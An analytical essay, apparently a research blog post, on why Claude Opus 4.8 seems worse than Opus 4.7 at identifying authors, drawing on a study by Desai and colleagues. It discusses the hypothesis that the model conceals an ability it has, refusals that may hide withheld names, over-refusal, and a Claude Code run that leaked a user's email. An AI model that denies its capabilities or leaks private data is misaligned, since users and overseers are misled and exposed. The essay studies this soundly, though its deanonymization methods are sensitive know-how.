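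These results remove several of the doubts about the spring reports. The reviewers' reason for taking part was not that a model had already named them, and most are not celebrities. Desai and colleagues also used 34 recent research papers to measure how often a model could name an author from the topic alone. When Opus 5.5 saw only five keywords and named two researchers who work on the problem, it included one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, it did so 53% of the time. When asked who wrote the full text, it was right for 76% of the papers. Topic clues therefore explain much of the success on papers, but probably not all of it.

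Desai and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.7 or 4.8 on naming people, so their study can't show what happened between those versions. But through the API, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused on fewer than 2% of documents, so any reluctance in Opus 4.8 didn't fully carry over to its successors.

However, the setting made a large difference. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments through the API, but for 323 of them (26%) through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The model's weights were presumably the same in both, so most of the missing answers in Claude Code are weak evidence of what the model can do. Claude Code can also leak information. In an early run, it quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text the account holder had written.

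Models often gave grounds other than privacy when they declined. Fable 5.2 produced 162 replies that either explicitly refused or concluded that the author was "anonymous". Only 50 of them mentioned privacy or the danger of accusing the wrong person, and the "anonymous" verdicts mostly cited insufficient evidence. That reason may be accurate, since a short comment by an obscure user often doesn't identify anyone. But a model that had a name and withheld it could give the same reason.

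One self-report in the study predicted accuracy fairly well. Desai and colleagues gave a model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the author of 76% of the conference reviews by people it rated 3, and of none by people it rated 0. But one model's ratings also predicted another model's accuracy. The ratings may therefore reflect how prominent a person is online, which an outsider could also estimate, so they don't show that a model has privileged access to what it knows.

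The ratings also missed some accounts that the model could identify. In a test with 565 Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5 had identified 197 from real comments, but it did not rate 31 of those as familiar. A user who believed the model when it said it barely knew an account would have been wrong about roughly one in six of the accounts it could name.

### Five explanations for the difference

Users have proposed several explanations for the change between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The table shows what each one predicts for Opus 4.8 on the kinds of tests already described for the Danish mayor. Here, brief retraining means teaching the model to name some authors and then testing it on others.

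| Explanation | Forced choice among named candidates | Near misses | Repeated sampling | Base model | Brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ability is intact and the model denies it | As good as Opus 4.7 | Common, and close to the author | The right name slips out | Names the author | Right names return quickly |
| Training weakened the ability | Worse than Opus 4.7 | Common, but more scattered | The right name is rarer, even when the model guesses | Names the author | Small or slow gains |
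| Honesty training raised the bar for guessing | As good as Opus 4.7 | Few, because the model declines when unsure | Many refusals, but mostly right guesses | Names the author | Guesses return quickly, both right and wrong |
| The model is weaker in general | Worse, as on unrelated tasks | Common, but more scattered | The right name is rarer | May also do badly | Small gains |
| Prompts and chance explain the difference | No difference under the same prompts | Equally common in both versions | The gap closes with enough attempts | No difference | The same gains in both versions |
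| **Has anyone reported running it on Opus 4.8?** | No | Anecdotes only | Informal attempts without counts | No | No |

The closest thing to a forced-choice test is a trial with no reported count of correct answers. According to one of the messages that Järviniemi fed to Opus 4.7, it was trivial for Claude to pick the author of a text from a list of about 20 Finns. Random guessing would succeed about 5% of the time, so even three correct answers on three separate texts would be strong evidence that the model wasn't guessing. Nobody has published such a test on Opus 4.8.

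The base model behind Claude isn't available to outsiders, but a result from a Llama base model is suggestive. The blogger Dynomight asked ten chat models to name the author of a Dynomight post that wasn't yet public. Only Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got it right, and five of the others guessed Scott Alexander. When someone gave the post to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, followed by the word "Author:", it continued with "dynomiiiiiiiiiight". The blog's subscription form had once used that spelling, so the model may have been reproducing the end of a familiar web page, which would still count as using what it knew about the author. But the chat models came from different base models, so the comparison doesn't show that post-training caused their failures.

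One possible explanation is that the model can still identify who wrote the text but denies that it can. This accounts well for both the refusals and the occasional success. Its supporters point out that the skill almost certainly comes from pretraining, and that teaching a model to deny a skill is easier than removing it. They also cite near misses, in which the model's reasoning mentions the author's profession or friends but stops before reaching a name.

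Near misses are weak evidence, though, because they also occur when a model probably doesn't know the author. When Piper submitted messages by a friend with little public writing, Opus 4.7 named two other members of the same chat group, one of them Piper herself. The friend's style or subjects suggested the right social group, but the model probably had no way to identify the friend.

The wrong guesses are a bigger problem for this view. If Opus 4.8 had learned only to decline, it should have given the right names when persuaded to guess. It could also have learned to give false names, as the censored Chinese models learned to give false accounts, but no one has shown that it did.

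If training weakened Opus 4.8's ability to recognize authors, that would explain the wrong guesses more simply. One suggestion is that Anthropic trained it on more machine-written text and less human writing, which would leave it with weaker memories of minor authors. This is speculation, since Anthropic hasn't disclosed such a change in any of the reports. It would explain why the model still sometimes recognized a prolific writer but not a minor one. But so would any other change that made recognition less reliable, because obscure authors are the hardest to name in every version.

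**A higher bar for guessing.** Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 over-refused on a bias test, which gives some independent support to the idea that its bar for guessing is higher. A model that had become this cautious about stating conclusions might also name authors less readily.

However, requiring more confidence before naming an author should by itself make the remaining guesses more accurate. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time overall, but 87% of the time on the quarter of answers to which it gave at least 25% confidence. If it had declined to give the others, it would have kept about 22 of its 27 correct answers per hundred texts and made only about three mistakes. Users of Opus 4.8 instead reported more refusals and poor guesses. This could be because they pressed the model to answer where it was least sure, but then a user whom Opus 4.7 had often identified should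 have seen the old success rate return once Opus 4.8 answered.

**A weaker model overall.** The evidence on general ability is mixed. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. But *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that it led a prominent ranking of general intelligence for about a week, and *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* describes it as an incremental upgrade that can work on tasks for longer. A general decline is therefore unlikely, though a model can improve on average and still get worse at one skill.

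**Prompts and chance.** Opus 4.7 was also unreliable, and its success rate varied widely between users. If a text has a 40% chance of success per attempt, as Järviniemi's first input did, the chance that every attempt fails is 22% for three attempts, 8% for five and 0.6% for ten. A report of no successes therefore means little without the number of attempts, which the users who described Opus 4.8's failures didn't give.

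The prompts may also have affected Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differently. Many users reused prompts that had worked on Opus 4.7, including some that told the model it had proven skill at the task. If Anthropic had trained Opus 4.8 to resist unsupported claims by users, those assurances could have caused refusals instead of preventing them. When a user spends a long time persuading the model, everything they write can also steer its guess.

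The amount of reasoning also matters. With the same weights, Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit accounts it had little knowledge of rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. Järviniemi's counts for Opus 4.7 come from runs with built-in reasoning switched off, while Opus 4.8 launched alongside a feature that keeps reasoning on. This difference should probably have helped Opus 4.8, so it doesn't explain the decline, but it makes the results harder to compare.

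Judging from the reports, Opus 4.8 probably declined the task more often than Opus 4.7 and sometimes denied an ability it had. The reports also give some reason to suspect that it recognized fewer minor authors, but they can't establish this. A wrong guess doesn't prove that a model has lost the ability, even when it appears to be trying. When Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments, it named the right user at least once for 36.8% of them, but all five times for only 25%. So it also gave at least one wrong answer for about a third of the comments whose author it could name.

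Anthropic could run all five tests, since it has the weights and the base models. None of the user reports cites an explanation from the company. Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their results before publishing, and suggest that developers could have their models refuse such requests more often. That might protect some anonymous writers, but a refusal worded as "I can't identify people from their writing" would give them a false sense of safety.

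Outsiders could still run the forced choice through the API, as long as both versions remain available. They would need new texts by minor authors whom Opus 4.7 can name, a list of 20 plausible candidates for each text, and the same short prompt for both models. If Opus 4.8 scored as well as Opus 4.7, it could still recognize those authors, and the question would be why it didn't name them without a list. A score near 5% would suggest that it had lost this ability, unless it was picking names just to satisfy the user.
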